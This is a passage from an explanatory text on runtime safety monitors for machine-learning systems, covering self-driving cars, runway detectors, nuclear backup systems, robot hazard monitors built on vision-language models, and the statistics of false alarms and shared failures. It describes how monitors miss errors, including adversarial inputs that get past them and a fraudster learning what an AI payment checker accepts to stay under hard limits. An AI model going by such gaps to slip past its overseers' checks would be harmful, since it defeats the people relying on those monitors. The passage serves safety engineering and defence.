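The problem returned in the autumn, with eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or an injury. The last three came days after a software update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo filed the new recall within days, as *Waymo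 issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. According to Wilkins, California's motor vehicle department said the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, a description that again combines a failure to recognize with a failure to respond.

For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep its cars off freeways altogether. This crude rule also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well, but a monitor can enforce it, because the cars can look up freeways on a map, whereas they could not reliably recognize the condition it replaces.

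### Images unlike the training data

To detect out-of-distribution images, Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property and marked off the extreme values, for example those beyond the 1% quantile. The monitor measures the same four properties in each new image and rejects the image if any is extreme.

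The method is fast and needs no examples of failure, but each additional property it checks adds false alarms. If four independent checks each reject 2% of ordinary images, together they reject nearly 8%.

These properties describe how an image looks overall, but not much about what is in it. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs, pedestrians in winter clothes when the network learned from summer images, and an overturned truck. A photograph of any of these can have ordinary brightness and edges. To detect that the content is new, a monitor has to interpret the scene, which probably means adding a second learned system with errors of its own. Deliberate attacks are even harder to detect, because an input designed to mislead the network is likely to get past a general-purpose monitor too.

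A more basic objection is that unfamiliar input is a poor stand-in for error, as Guérin and colleagues argue in *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need* (2023), which Dario and colleagues summarize. A network often copes with an image unlike anything in its training data, and it sometimes fails on an image that looks typical. Guérin and colleagues define a network's model scope as the set of inputs on which it gives acceptable answers. A monitor should try to detect inputs outside that scope, and its developers should grade it on the errors it catches.

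The objection is sound, and it changes how to read many published studies. If a monitor separates daytime from night-time images perfectly, but the network makes the same share of mistakes on both, the monitor's output provides no information about safety. But a monitor can only estimate the model scope, because determining whether an input belongs to it requires the correct answer for that input. Ferreira and colleagues, who include Guérin, still want developers to test monitors separately on fog, new objects and other unfamiliar inputs, because a monitor that catches errors in one of these conditions may miss them in another.

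One way to narrow the gap is to train the monitor on how much bad images hurt the network. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe this for a network that classifies road signs. They begin with clear photographs of German signs and add artificial haze and blur. For haze, each pixel $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)x + \varepsilon C,$$

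where $C$ is the colour of the haze and $\varepsilon$ is its strength, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for a uniform block of colour. Each combination of haze and blur produces a new copy of the whole data set. They run the sign classifier on each copy, record its accuracy, and label every image in the copy accordingly. In their example, accuracy above 70% means that the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% that it must limit its speed, and below 40% that it must stop or hand over to a person. A second network then learns to predict the label from the image alone.

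This monitor is an improvement because it ignores haze that doesn't harm the classifier. But the label describes the classifier's average accuracy at a given level of haze and blur, so the monitor can't predict which individual signs the classifier will misread. Its developers also trained it only on the kinds of damage they thought to simulate. The limits in the example are loose, since the car still drives normally when the classifier is just over 70% accurate and misreads almost three signs in ten. Vardal and colleagues say the real limits should come from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

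### Signs of error in the network and its output

To look for signs of error inside the runway network, Dario and colleagues used a method called box abstraction. It works on the values in the network's last layer before the output:

1. The developers run the network on the training images and record these values for every runway it detects.
2. They keep the values from correct detections and discard the others.
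3. They divide the remaining values into groups, and find the lowest and highest value in each dimension within a group. These limits form a box.
4. In operation, the monitor accepts a detection if its values fall inside one of the boxes, and rejects it otherwise.

The monitor is fast and doesn't require retraining the network, but it needs access to the network's internals, which a company that buys its AI from a supplier may not have. It can miss a wrong detection that produces values inside a box. It also examines only the runways that the network has detected, so if the network finds no runway, there are no values to compare with the boxes. The same gap would matter a great deal in a car, where a missed pedestrian is often the worst error.

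A signal that is easier to obtain is the confidence score that the network attaches to its own answer, but networks often give high scores to wrong answers. A monitor can also check for consistency, such as whether detected objects have plausible sizes and positions, and whether they change category or disappear from one moment to the next. Such a monitor could have detected a problem in the Uber car in Tempe, whose software kept changing its classification of the woman. But the accident doesn't show how often the labels also changed on uneventful drives, which engineers have to know before they let a car brake on this signal.

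### Agreement among separately trained networks

A monitor can also run several other networks on the same input and count how many agree with the primary system. This is useful in medicine, where a hospital may buy software whose internal workings it cannot inspect. Suppose the software reads CT scans of the head and reports whether there is bleeding in the brain. The hospital adds a monitor made of five networks that other developers trained separately. The signal is how many of them disagree with the software's report. If the monitor raises an alarm, a radiologist looks at the scan again.

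If each of the five is right on 90% of scans and their errors are independent, a monitor that raises an alarm when at least three of them contradict the software catches 99.1% of the software's errors and flags only 0.9% of its correct answers. If the monitor raises an alarm after a single contradiction, it catches practically every error but flags 41% of the correct answers, which most radiology departments would find intolerable.

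The assumption of independence is optimistic, because the software's errors probably fall mainly on difficult scans, and a scan with a faint bleed is difficult for every network. If each of the five networks is right on only half of the scans that the software gets wrong, the rule requiring three contradictions catches 50% of the errors instead of 99.1%. Requiring only one contradiction would still catch 97%, but with the same high rate of false alarms. Vardal and colleagues also mention that unexpected changes in medical imaging hardware or software can lead to missed or mistaken diagnoses. After such a change, all five networks could give the same wrong answer because they were trained on scans from the old equipment.

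### What three monitors did for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues use three measures to compare different kinds of monitors. Let $n$ be the number of test images, $f(x_i)$ the network's answer for image $x_i$, and $y_i$ the correct answer. Let $m(x_i)$ be 1 if the monitor rejects the image and 0 if it accepts it. An expression in square brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false.

- Safety gain is the share of images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image: $SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i [f(x_i) \neq y_i]\, m(x_i)$.
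- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image: $RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i [f(x_i) \neq y_i]\,(1 - m(x_i))$.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the image anyway: $AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i [f(x_i) = y_i]\, m(x_i)$.

All three are shares of the whole test set. Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to the network's own error rate, and an availability cost of 0.3 means the monitor needlessly rejects 30% of all images.

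The network was a small, fast object detector trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Dario and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the network found every runway, invented none, and placed each box accurately. The area shared by the network's box and the true box had to be at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on about 20% of the test images. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and gives the share of rejected images on which the network was wrong.

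| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Position rule | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Position rule and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues point out that the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which they take as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement one another.

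The result looks weaker when compared with random rejection. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41%. The position rule and the check on image properties did hardly better than chance. The network was wrong on 20% of the test set, and it was wrong on 22% and 21% of the images they rejected. Only the boxes, which monitor the network itself, were clearly informative, as one would expect from Guérin and colleagues' argument. The nearly additive gains do not prove much either, because three independent random monitors would also produce them.

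The position rule is mainly meant to keep the system out of conditions it wasn't designed for, and there is a good case for doing that even if the network performs well there. But an engineer who needs a monitor to catch errors should not expect much help from it. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

### The same monitors on damaged images

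The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues damaged all 2,212 images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The position rule played no part because the damage didn't alter the aircraft's recorded position.

With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The check on image properties rejected every image, so it left no residual hazard. The boxes caught so few of the errors that the residual hazard was still 0.769, and they rejected a much larger proportion of the network's right answers than of its wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied closely to the network is sensitive to whatever disturbs the network. Missed runways may also contribute, since heavy noise probably makes the network miss many of them, which leaves the boxes with nothing to check.

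The check on image properties achieved this success by reducing availability. With the lightest noise, the network was still right on 68% of images, but the check rejected practically all of them. With medium-strength frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, but the check caught less than a sixth of these errors because most of the blurred images stayed within the normal range on all four properties.

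Based on these results, Dario and colleagues recommend using the image-property monitor first, to remove obviously damaged images, and then the box monitor, to judge the rest. They accept a high rejection rate on damaged images because, they say, such images are rare in practice. Camera faults may be rare, but fog lasts for hours. In medium fog the check rejected about 79% of images, even though the network was right on 74%. An aircraft approaching through that fog would lose most of its usable images when the pilots could also see little.

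### Why most alarms can be false

The network in the runway experiment failed on one image in five. A system good enough to put into service should fail far less often. When failures are rarer, a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false, even if the monitor itself doesn't change.

Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 95% of unsafe decisions and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. In a million decisions, 100 are unsafe, and the monitor catches 95 of them and misses 5. It also raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 safe decisions. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

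In general, if $p$ is the share of decisions that are unsafe, $d$ the share of unsafe decisions that the monitor catches, and $q$ the share of safe decisions that set it off, then the probability that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)q}.$$

Catching more of the unsafe decisions barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the monitor caught all of them, only 0.99% of its alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 safe decisions, roughly a hundredth of the original rate.

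However, only about 1 in 198,000 of the decisions that the monitor lets through is unsafe, compared with 1 in 10,000 without a monitor. The monitor in this example therefore makes the system much safer, even though an alarm is very weak evidence that a particular decision is dangerous. So many false alarms may be acceptable if each one only causes a computer to repeat a calculation. But if each alarm calls a person, that person will find nothing wrong about 99 times in 100 and may stop taking the alarms seriously.

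A car's monitor needs a lower false-alarm rate because it makes so many decisions. The braking monitor checks the road ten times a second, so with a 1% false-alarm rate per check, it would brake for no reason every ten seconds on average. To keep needless emergency stops to one in 1,000 hours of driving, it must raise fewer than 3 false alarms in 100 million checks. The designer can require several alarms in a row before braking, which filters out brief disturbances such as a stray reflection but delays braking. This helps much less with a cloud of steam, which the lidar will detect at every check until the car has passed it.

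### Setting the threshold

Most of these signals are numbers, such as a count of contradictions or the distance of a value from its normal range. The designer picks the threshold at which the number triggers an alarm. A more sensitive threshold results in fewer missed errors but more false alarms, so the right choice depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

Let $C_M$ be the cost of a missed detection and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. With the measures from the runway experiment, the expected cost per decision is

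$$C_M \cdot RH + C_F \cdot AC,$$

and the designer looks for the threshold that makes this sum smallest. The same reasoning applies to a single decision. If the probability that it is unsafe, given the signal, is $P$, letting it through costs $P \cdot C_M$ on average and stopping it costs $(1-P) \cdot C_F$. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when

$$P > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

This assumes that the fallback prevents the harm completely and that a correct alarm costs nothing.

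If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should act whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. The great majority of its alarms can be false even when it is set correctly. The monitor that was right in 0.94% of its alarms is worth having if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. If the fallback prevents only half of the harm, that ratio has to be twice as high.

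For the runway detector, the same calculation shows which monitors are worth using. If a miss is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless rejection, it is better to use no monitor. Above that ratio, the boxes alone are the best choice until the ratio reaches about 4, when the position rule is worth adding. The image properties are worth adding as well when the ratio approaches 5. A wrong runway position near the ground is surely more than five times as bad as one discarded image, so the full set looks like an easy choice.

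These results apply only to a network that fails on a fifth of its images. Suppose a better network failed on 1 image in 1,000, and the three monitors still caught 48% of its errors and rejected 39% of its correct answers. Using all three would then be better than using no monitor only if a miss were at least about 800 times as harmful as a needless rejection. Developers who improve a network without revisiting the monitor's threshold may therefore end up with a monitor that does more harm than good.

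The harm from a monitor's errors is harder to estimate than the formula suggests. For a car, the harm from a false alarm depends on how close the traffic behind it is, so a monitor with a rear-facing sensor could reasonably use a more sensitive threshold when the road behind is empty. The people who benefit from fewer false alarms are also often not the people put at risk. When Uber delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid false alarms, its engineers and passengers got a smoother ride, while people crossing the road bore the additional risk.

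A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive, so the monitor can use a more sensitive threshold. Waymo's June update, for example, made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Vardal and colleagues' example has two limits for the same reason, with a lower speed at the first and a stop at the second. If slowing down causes a twentieth as much disruption as an emergency stop and would prevent the same harm, the car can start to slow at roughly a twentieth of the probability that would justify stopping. Slowing down often prevents less harm than stopping would, and the designer then has to count the difference against the gentler response.

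## Deciding how simple the monitor should be

The braking monitor in the car at 50 km/h compares one distance with one threshold. An engineer can read the whole program, prove what it does and test it thoroughly. But the monitor can't recognize that a row of cones closes a lane, because the gaps between them are wide enough to drive through. It also brakes for a cloud of steam. A monitor built on a vision-language model, a large neural network that processes images and text, might handle both situations correctly. However, nobody can prove what such a model will do with the next image, so a developer who uses one to check a learned controller has to check the monitor as well.

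### Sizewell B's simple backup

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs on about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts so that it is rarely out of service. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the system was only required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The other system is hard-wired and does far less. It is simple enough that its engineers might claim it has no design faults.

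Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much weight to give such a claim, after one of them had helped assess the plant. Regulators would be right to reject a claim that the backup is certainly free of faults, but on good evidence they might accept that it probably is. Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect". A perfect backup never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it is in use. They leave aside worn-out hardware, which engineers understand better than design faults. Perfection is different from matching a specification, because a program can match a wrong specification exactly and still be dangerous.

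Let $p_A$ be the probability that the software system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the backup is imperfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the backup is perfect, it shuts the reactor down whatever the software does.
2. If the backup is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails on every demand that defeats the software.
3. Both systems can therefore fail together only if the software fails and the backup is imperfect, so

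$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

We can multiply the two probabilities only if the events they describe are independent. Failures of two systems usually aren't, because a demand that defeats one system tends to be difficult for the other too. But whether the backup contains a fault was settled when its engineers finished it, and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If we already know $p_A$ and $p_B$, a software failure today therefore doesn't change the probability that the backup has a fault.

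Suppose that $p_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ is 1 in 100. Imagine 100 versions of the backup, each built by a comparable team to the same standard. On average, 99 of them have no fault, so they never fail when the software does. The other one has a fault and, under the worst-case assumption, fails whenever the software does, so the reactor's protection fails on one demand in 1,000. Averaged over all 100 versions, the protection fails on one demand in 100,000. Now suppose instead that the backup is known to fail on one demand in 100. If its failures include all the demands that defeat the software, the backup doesn't help, and the protection still fails on one demand in 1,000.

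A real plant has only one backup, which either has a fault or doesn't. The average of 1 in 100,000 therefore measures how confident we can be in the plant, not a frequency that anyone would observe there.

### Where the numbers come from

Assessors don't know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and their beliefs about the two can be linked. If the software fails a test because its developers misunderstood a safety requirement, the backup's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for causes that would defeat both systems, and assume that any such cause makes failure certain. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates for the case where no such cause exists, then

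$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + (1 - C) \times P_A \times P_B.$$

In their example, $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $P_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $P_B$ is $10^{-2}$. The bound is then about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or one demand in 50,000.

Half of that total comes from $C$. If the engineers improved the backup until $P_B$ was $10^{-4}$, the bound would fall only to about $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$. So once a backup is reasonably simple, improving it further achieves little unless the engineers can also rule out shared causes.

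The evidence for the three numbers varies in strength. Engineers can estimate $P_A$ by running random tests that resemble real demands, which is practical down to about $10^{-4}$. The value of $C$ follows a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. $P_B$ has the weakest support. Littlewood and Rushby chose a cautious value and admit that nobody had experience estimating such a probability.

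Testing may not help much with $P_B$ either. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, point out that, in the worst case, even an endless run of successful tests doesn't raise confidence in perfection, because an imperfect backup that almost never fails would pass them too. They propose a weaker claim, that the backup is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its probability of failure on a demand is below some very small number $\varepsilon$. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ gives 99% confidence that the backup will never fail in the plant's lifetime. If $p_B$ is now the probability that the backup isn't quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

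$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A \times p_B.$$

With $p_A$ at $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ at $10^{-2}$, this bound is about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, eleven times as high as the bound for a possibly perfect backup. The weaker claim is easier to support, but the formula does not count the software's reliability when the backup is quasi-perfect. A designer who needs a stronger result has to choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ and find the evidence for it.

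### From a backup to a monitor

A reactor can safely shut down, so either protection system may act alone. An aircraft's fuel system has to keep working, and a monitor can only raise an alarm for something else to act on. Littlewood and Rushby extend their bound to this arrangement. The working system runs continuously, so they describe it by $F_A$, the rate at which it fails dangerously. The rate of dangerous failures that the monitor misses is then at most

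$$M_1 + F_A \times P_{B1},$$

where $P_{B1}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and $M_1$ covers failures of sensors and other parts that the two share. If the car's controller failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the probability of a fault in the monitor were 1%, the bound would be one missed failure in a million hours, plus $M_1$.

This reasoning supports a practice that aircraft guidelines already recommend. Software for the most critical functions must meet Level A, the highest level of assurance, but the guidelines suggest that a Level C working system with a Level A monitor can also qualify. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* associates Level C with a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and Level A with $10^{-9}$. Demonstrating the lower rate by testing alone would take about 114,000 years. It makes sense to apply the most demanding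 analysis to a small program, as in the doer/checker pattern.

False alarms need a separate bound:

$$M_2 + F_{B2} \times P_{B2}.$$

Here $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect (meaning that it can raise false alarms), $F_{B2}$ is how often an imperfect monitor would raise them, and $M_2$ again covers shared parts. The working system's reliability doesn't appear in this formula because a monitor can raise a false alarm by itself at any moment, whereas a missed failure requires both the working system and the monitor to go wrong.

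Littlewood and Rushby therefore want much stronger evidence about false alarms when these are dangerous. A $P_{B1}$ of $10^{-3}$ already greatly reduces the risk from missed failures, but $P_{B2}$ may have to be as low as $10^{-6}$. This requirement can be less strict if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, or if the alarm only prompts a pilot to go through a checklist.

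### A fuel warning ignored by design

In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two of its engines over Europe. The crew found that the tanks feeding those engines were empty and the tanks feeding the other two were very low, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel in other tanks. They declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

In Littlewood and Rushby's account of the failure, two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between the aircraft's tanks, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge. Both had known faults but still met the minimum requirements for flight. The computer in charge worked out the right commands but could not send them to the pumps over the aircraft's data network.

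A separate, simpler device measured the fuel levels and issued a warning when they fell too low. But the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore this device unless both control computers had failed, and one of them still counted as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby found no explanation for the rule. They guess that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working control computer had more sensor data and could judge the fuel levels more accurately. The investigators recommended that the simple device should always be able to trigger the warning.

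The simple monitor was right, but the designers had let a more complicated system override it, so making it simpler or proving it correct wouldn't have helped. The same flawed health test had also put the wrong computer in control of the pumps, which is why Littlewood and Rushby count the incident as a common-cause failure. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead of waiting for the engine tanks to run low. This could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms.

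They contrast this missed warning with a harmful false alarm on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, in May 1997. A monitor treated any reported roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data connection had failed, and triggered a reset. The aircraft was stalling repeatedly and really was rolling that fast. The reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a failed connection.

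Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the probability of perfection should cover only whether the monitor follows its rule. How well the rule matches the danger varies from one occasion to the next, so it has to be treated as an ordinary failure rate. A proof might show that the car's braking program always responds when the lidar reports an obstacle within 20 metres, but not that a person lying in the road will produce enough reflections, or that steam won't. The multiplication therefore applies to faults in the program but not to these gaps in the rule.

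### Hazards that a short rule can't express

Some dangers are hard to express as a short rule. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills. A short program can block every payment above £1,000 and every payment to an account that isn't on an approved list. But it can't tell whether a £900 invoice from an approved supplier is for work the supplier actually did. To judge that, a monitor has to make sense of the invoice, the contract and perhaps a chain of emails.

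For robots, the difficulty is often what a scene means. A wet-floor sign is a small obstacle, but it also warns that the floor around it is slippery. A forklift needs more room than its outline suggests because it may suddenly move. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, built a monitor called CORE for hazards like these. It works in three stages:

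1. A vision-language model examines the camera image and writes short rules, for example that the area around the wet-floor sign or between the cones is unsafe.
2. A perception system finds the named objects and marks the safe and unsafe areas on a grid of 20-centimetre squares.
3. A control barrier function, the kind of filter described earlier for the car approaching a wall, adjusts the robot's commands to keep it out of the unsafe areas.

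The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In the unsafe tasks, the robot's ordinary controller was steering it toward a place it could physically reach but should not have entered. All the monitors in the comparison used the same filter and differed only in where their rules came from.

| Source of the rules | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks handled safely |
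|---|---|---|
| Distances to obstacles only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| General rules that a language model wrote beforehand | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| CORE, with rules written during operation | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Correct rules supplied beforehand | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The filter that used only distances failed every time, although it worked as designed. This is the best evidence here that a monitor can be too simple. However, to show this, Ravichandran and colleagues deliberately picked cases where avoiding obstacles isn't enough. They also used only six different unsafe tasks, each repeated five times. On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 runs on safe tasks and 13 of 15 on unsafe ones.

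### What the extra capability costs

A success rate of 28 in 30 is good for a robot in an unfamiliar building, but the failure rate is still far higher than those in the Sizewell argument. CORE's developers also can't claim that its vision-language model is possibly perfect, because a single failure in testing disproves perfection. They derive a probabilistic guarantee that no more than 10% of the robot's journeys will be unsafe, but this depends on estimates of how often the model detects hazards.

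The choice of model also greatly affects accuracy and speed. On 100 test images, the model used in CORE, Gemma 3 27B, judged 85% of the unsafe areas correctly and took 4.1 seconds on average. A smaller version took 2.2 seconds but judged only 67% correctly. Another model reasoned for 26.6 seconds and reached 73%. These are older models, small enough to run on or near a robot. The best current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't necessarily be faster. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, solved 23 of 54 tasks with moving objects when the simulation paused while it thought, but only 17 when the simulation kept running.

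Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, estimate that large models used as monitors can run about one check a second. A lighter learned monitor, which compares the robot's state and the movement of objects with those in successful demonstrations, can respond in under 100 milliseconds. The car at 50 km/h travels 57 metres in the 4.1 seconds that CORE's model needs. A large model is therefore too slow for emergency braking, but it could check the company's payments, because most invoices can wait a minute.

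Some developers use large models even more sparingly. In the experiments in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a vision-language model checked a video of the robot's progress for signs of failure only twice per task, although the software allowed more frequent checks. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes a lightweight monitor with a similar purpose, which should detect failures early and raise few false alarms.

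Predicting whether a robot will finish its task is useful, but it is a poor guide to safety. Dong and colleagues describe a simulated test in which models controlling a robot completed 91.3% of their tasks when the simulation paused for them, but only 19.8% without a safety incident. When the simulation kept running, they completed 94.1% of the tasks, but collisions rose 12.3-fold and they finished only 0.7% without an incident. A monitor that checked only for completion would have approved nearly all of those runs.

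### A hard limit beneath a capable adviser

One compromise is to keep the simple monitor and add a more capable one above it. In the car, the lidar monitor would still brake for obstacles within 20 metres. A vision-language model would examine the scene every second or so and lower the permitted speed if it recognized a closed lane or a school letting out. Li and colleagues describe the same division for robots, in which slow reasoning runs about once a second above a fast loop that enforces physical limits about 100 times a second.

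The adviser and the hard limit need a clear order of authority. If the adviser can only add restrictions, its mistakes can't weaken the limit, and whatever engineers have proved about the limit remains true. If the adviser can also lift the limit, for example by classifying an obstacle as steam, engineers can no longer rely on that proof. The A340's designers made the second choice when they let the state of the control computers determine whether the simple fuel warning counted. Designers will be under pressure to make it again, because simple monitors raise annoying false alarms and a capable model seems well suited to dismissing them.

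An adviser that can only add restrictions still raises false alarms, on top of those from the hard limit. Hard limits can also be too strict. Li and colleagues note that geometric filters sometimes block valid actions, and that repeated corrections can gradually push a learned controller into situations unlike its training data, where it performs worse.

Proving that a hard limit works doesn't rule out harm within that limit. Suppose the company's program permits at most £1,000 per payment and £5,000 per day, and a language model holds back any invoice that looks suspicious. An engineer can prove from the program that the company can lose at most £5,000 a day, even if the model fails completely. But someone who has learned what the model accepts could send five false £900 invoices a day and collect £90,000 in 20 working days without breaking either limit. The hard limit gives the company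 time to notice the fraud, so its usefulness depends on the checks somebody makes in that time.

A designer can also use a fast detector to decide when to consult a more capable model. Dong and colleagues describe a system called AESOP, in which a small on-board program flags unusual observations and a large language model then selects a fallback. Meanwhile, a controller keeps each fallback possible. In tests, the robot reached safety in every scenario, far more often than one whose planner ignored the large model's delay. The small detector is the weak point, because the system never consults the large model about an unfamiliar hazard that the detector fails to flag.

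### Rules from a large model, enforced by a small program

CORE is another compromise. The large model writes rules and a much simpler component enforces them, so the large model never judges individual commands. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole plans in a system called RoboGuard. The designer supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone and staying out of hazardous areas. A language model combines these with the robot's current map and writes specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. A small program then checks each step of the robot's proposed plan against the specific rules. If the plan obeys every rule, the robot carries it out. If it doesn't, the program substitutes one that does.

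The researchers prove that the resulting plan always obeys the written rules, however dangerous the original plan was, but they acknowledge that the robot is only as safe as those rules. In some tests, the right rules depended on subtleties, such as a hammer being a possible weapon as well as a tool, and the language model sometimes missed them. Safety depends equally on the robot's map. In one demonstration, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about avoiding them until the robot had found one. The proof doesn't protect people the robot never detects.

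CORE's results show the same pattern. In simulation, two of its three failures occurred because the vision-language model didn't identify the right rules in time, and the third came from placing a hazard wrongly on the map. Enforcement caused no failures there or on the real robot. Proving the enforcement program correct is therefore worthwhile but has limited effect. Suppose the large model omits the necessary rule in 7% of dangerous situations, and the enforcement program fails in 1% of the rest. Together they miss about 8%, and a perfect enforcement program would reduce that to 7%.

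Other versions of this design do the slow reasoning in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FORTRESS. Large models list general types of hazard, such as high temperature or being near a person, and suggest places where the robot could retreat. After an alarm, a fast planner finds a route to one of those places that avoids anything too similar in meaning to a listed hazard. A smaller model measures the similarity by converting phrases into lists of numbers. It can distinguish a ladder, which is harmless, from a person on a ladder, whom the robot might injure.

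FORTRESS is fast when speed matters, but its accuracy depends heavily on that smaller model. Ganai and colleagues tried three such models on descriptions that a four-legged robot collected in a room under construction. The best averaged 90% accuracy across safe and unsafe descriptions, and the others averaged 73% and 66%. The model that scored 73% had reached 97% on artificial descriptions of hazards for boats. A developer who had tested only on the boat data would have chosen the wrong model for the room under construction.

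People can verify the rules if the large model writes them before the robot starts work. In Dong and colleagues' Safety Chip system, experts checked the formal rules before a four-legged robot used them. The robot stayed safe as the number of rules grew, but it did not when the same planner received the rules only in its instructions. Expert review takes time, so it can't cover hazards the robot first meets during operation.

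How simple the monitor can be depends on how well people know the site where the system will operate. In the CORE experiments, general rules written beforehand handled only 5 of the 30 unsafe runs safely, but correct rules for the specific site handled 29, one more than CORE. In a warehouse with fixed forklift routes, it's probably better to have a model draft the rules, experts check them and a small program enforce them. A city is harder because some hazards are known in advance and others aren't. An engineer can add a planned lane closure to a self-driving car's map as a rule that a simple monitor enforces. But if a road crew puts out cones after a burst pipe, the car needs a model that can recognize what the cones mean, and its developers have to treat that model as fallible.

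## Estimating how often the AI system and its monitor fail together

Littlewood and Rushby's bound does not help with a monitor that is known to miss some obstacles in the rain. Multiplying the failure rates of the controller and the monitor usually underestimates how often they fail together, sometimes by a large factor. If the car's controller misses one obstacle in 500 and its monitor also misses one in 500, multiplying gives an estimate that both miss the same obstacle once in 250,000.

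### Hard cases are hard for both

Suppose the car meets a million obstacles, 10,000 of them in heavy rain. In clear weather, the controller and the monitor each miss one obstacle in 1,000. In heavy rain, which blurs the camera image and scatters the lidar's light, each misses one in ten. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each kind of weather.

| Weather | Obstacles | Controller misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
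|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 990,000 | 990 | 990 | 1 |
| Heavy rain | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,990 | 1,990 | 101 |

The controller and the monitor both miss 101 obstacles, nearly all of them in the rain, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives an estimate of 4. The monitor misses only 0.2% of all obstacles but 5% of those the controller misses. Its coverage is therefore 95%, rather than the 99.8% a developer would expect after testing it on a random sample of obstacles.

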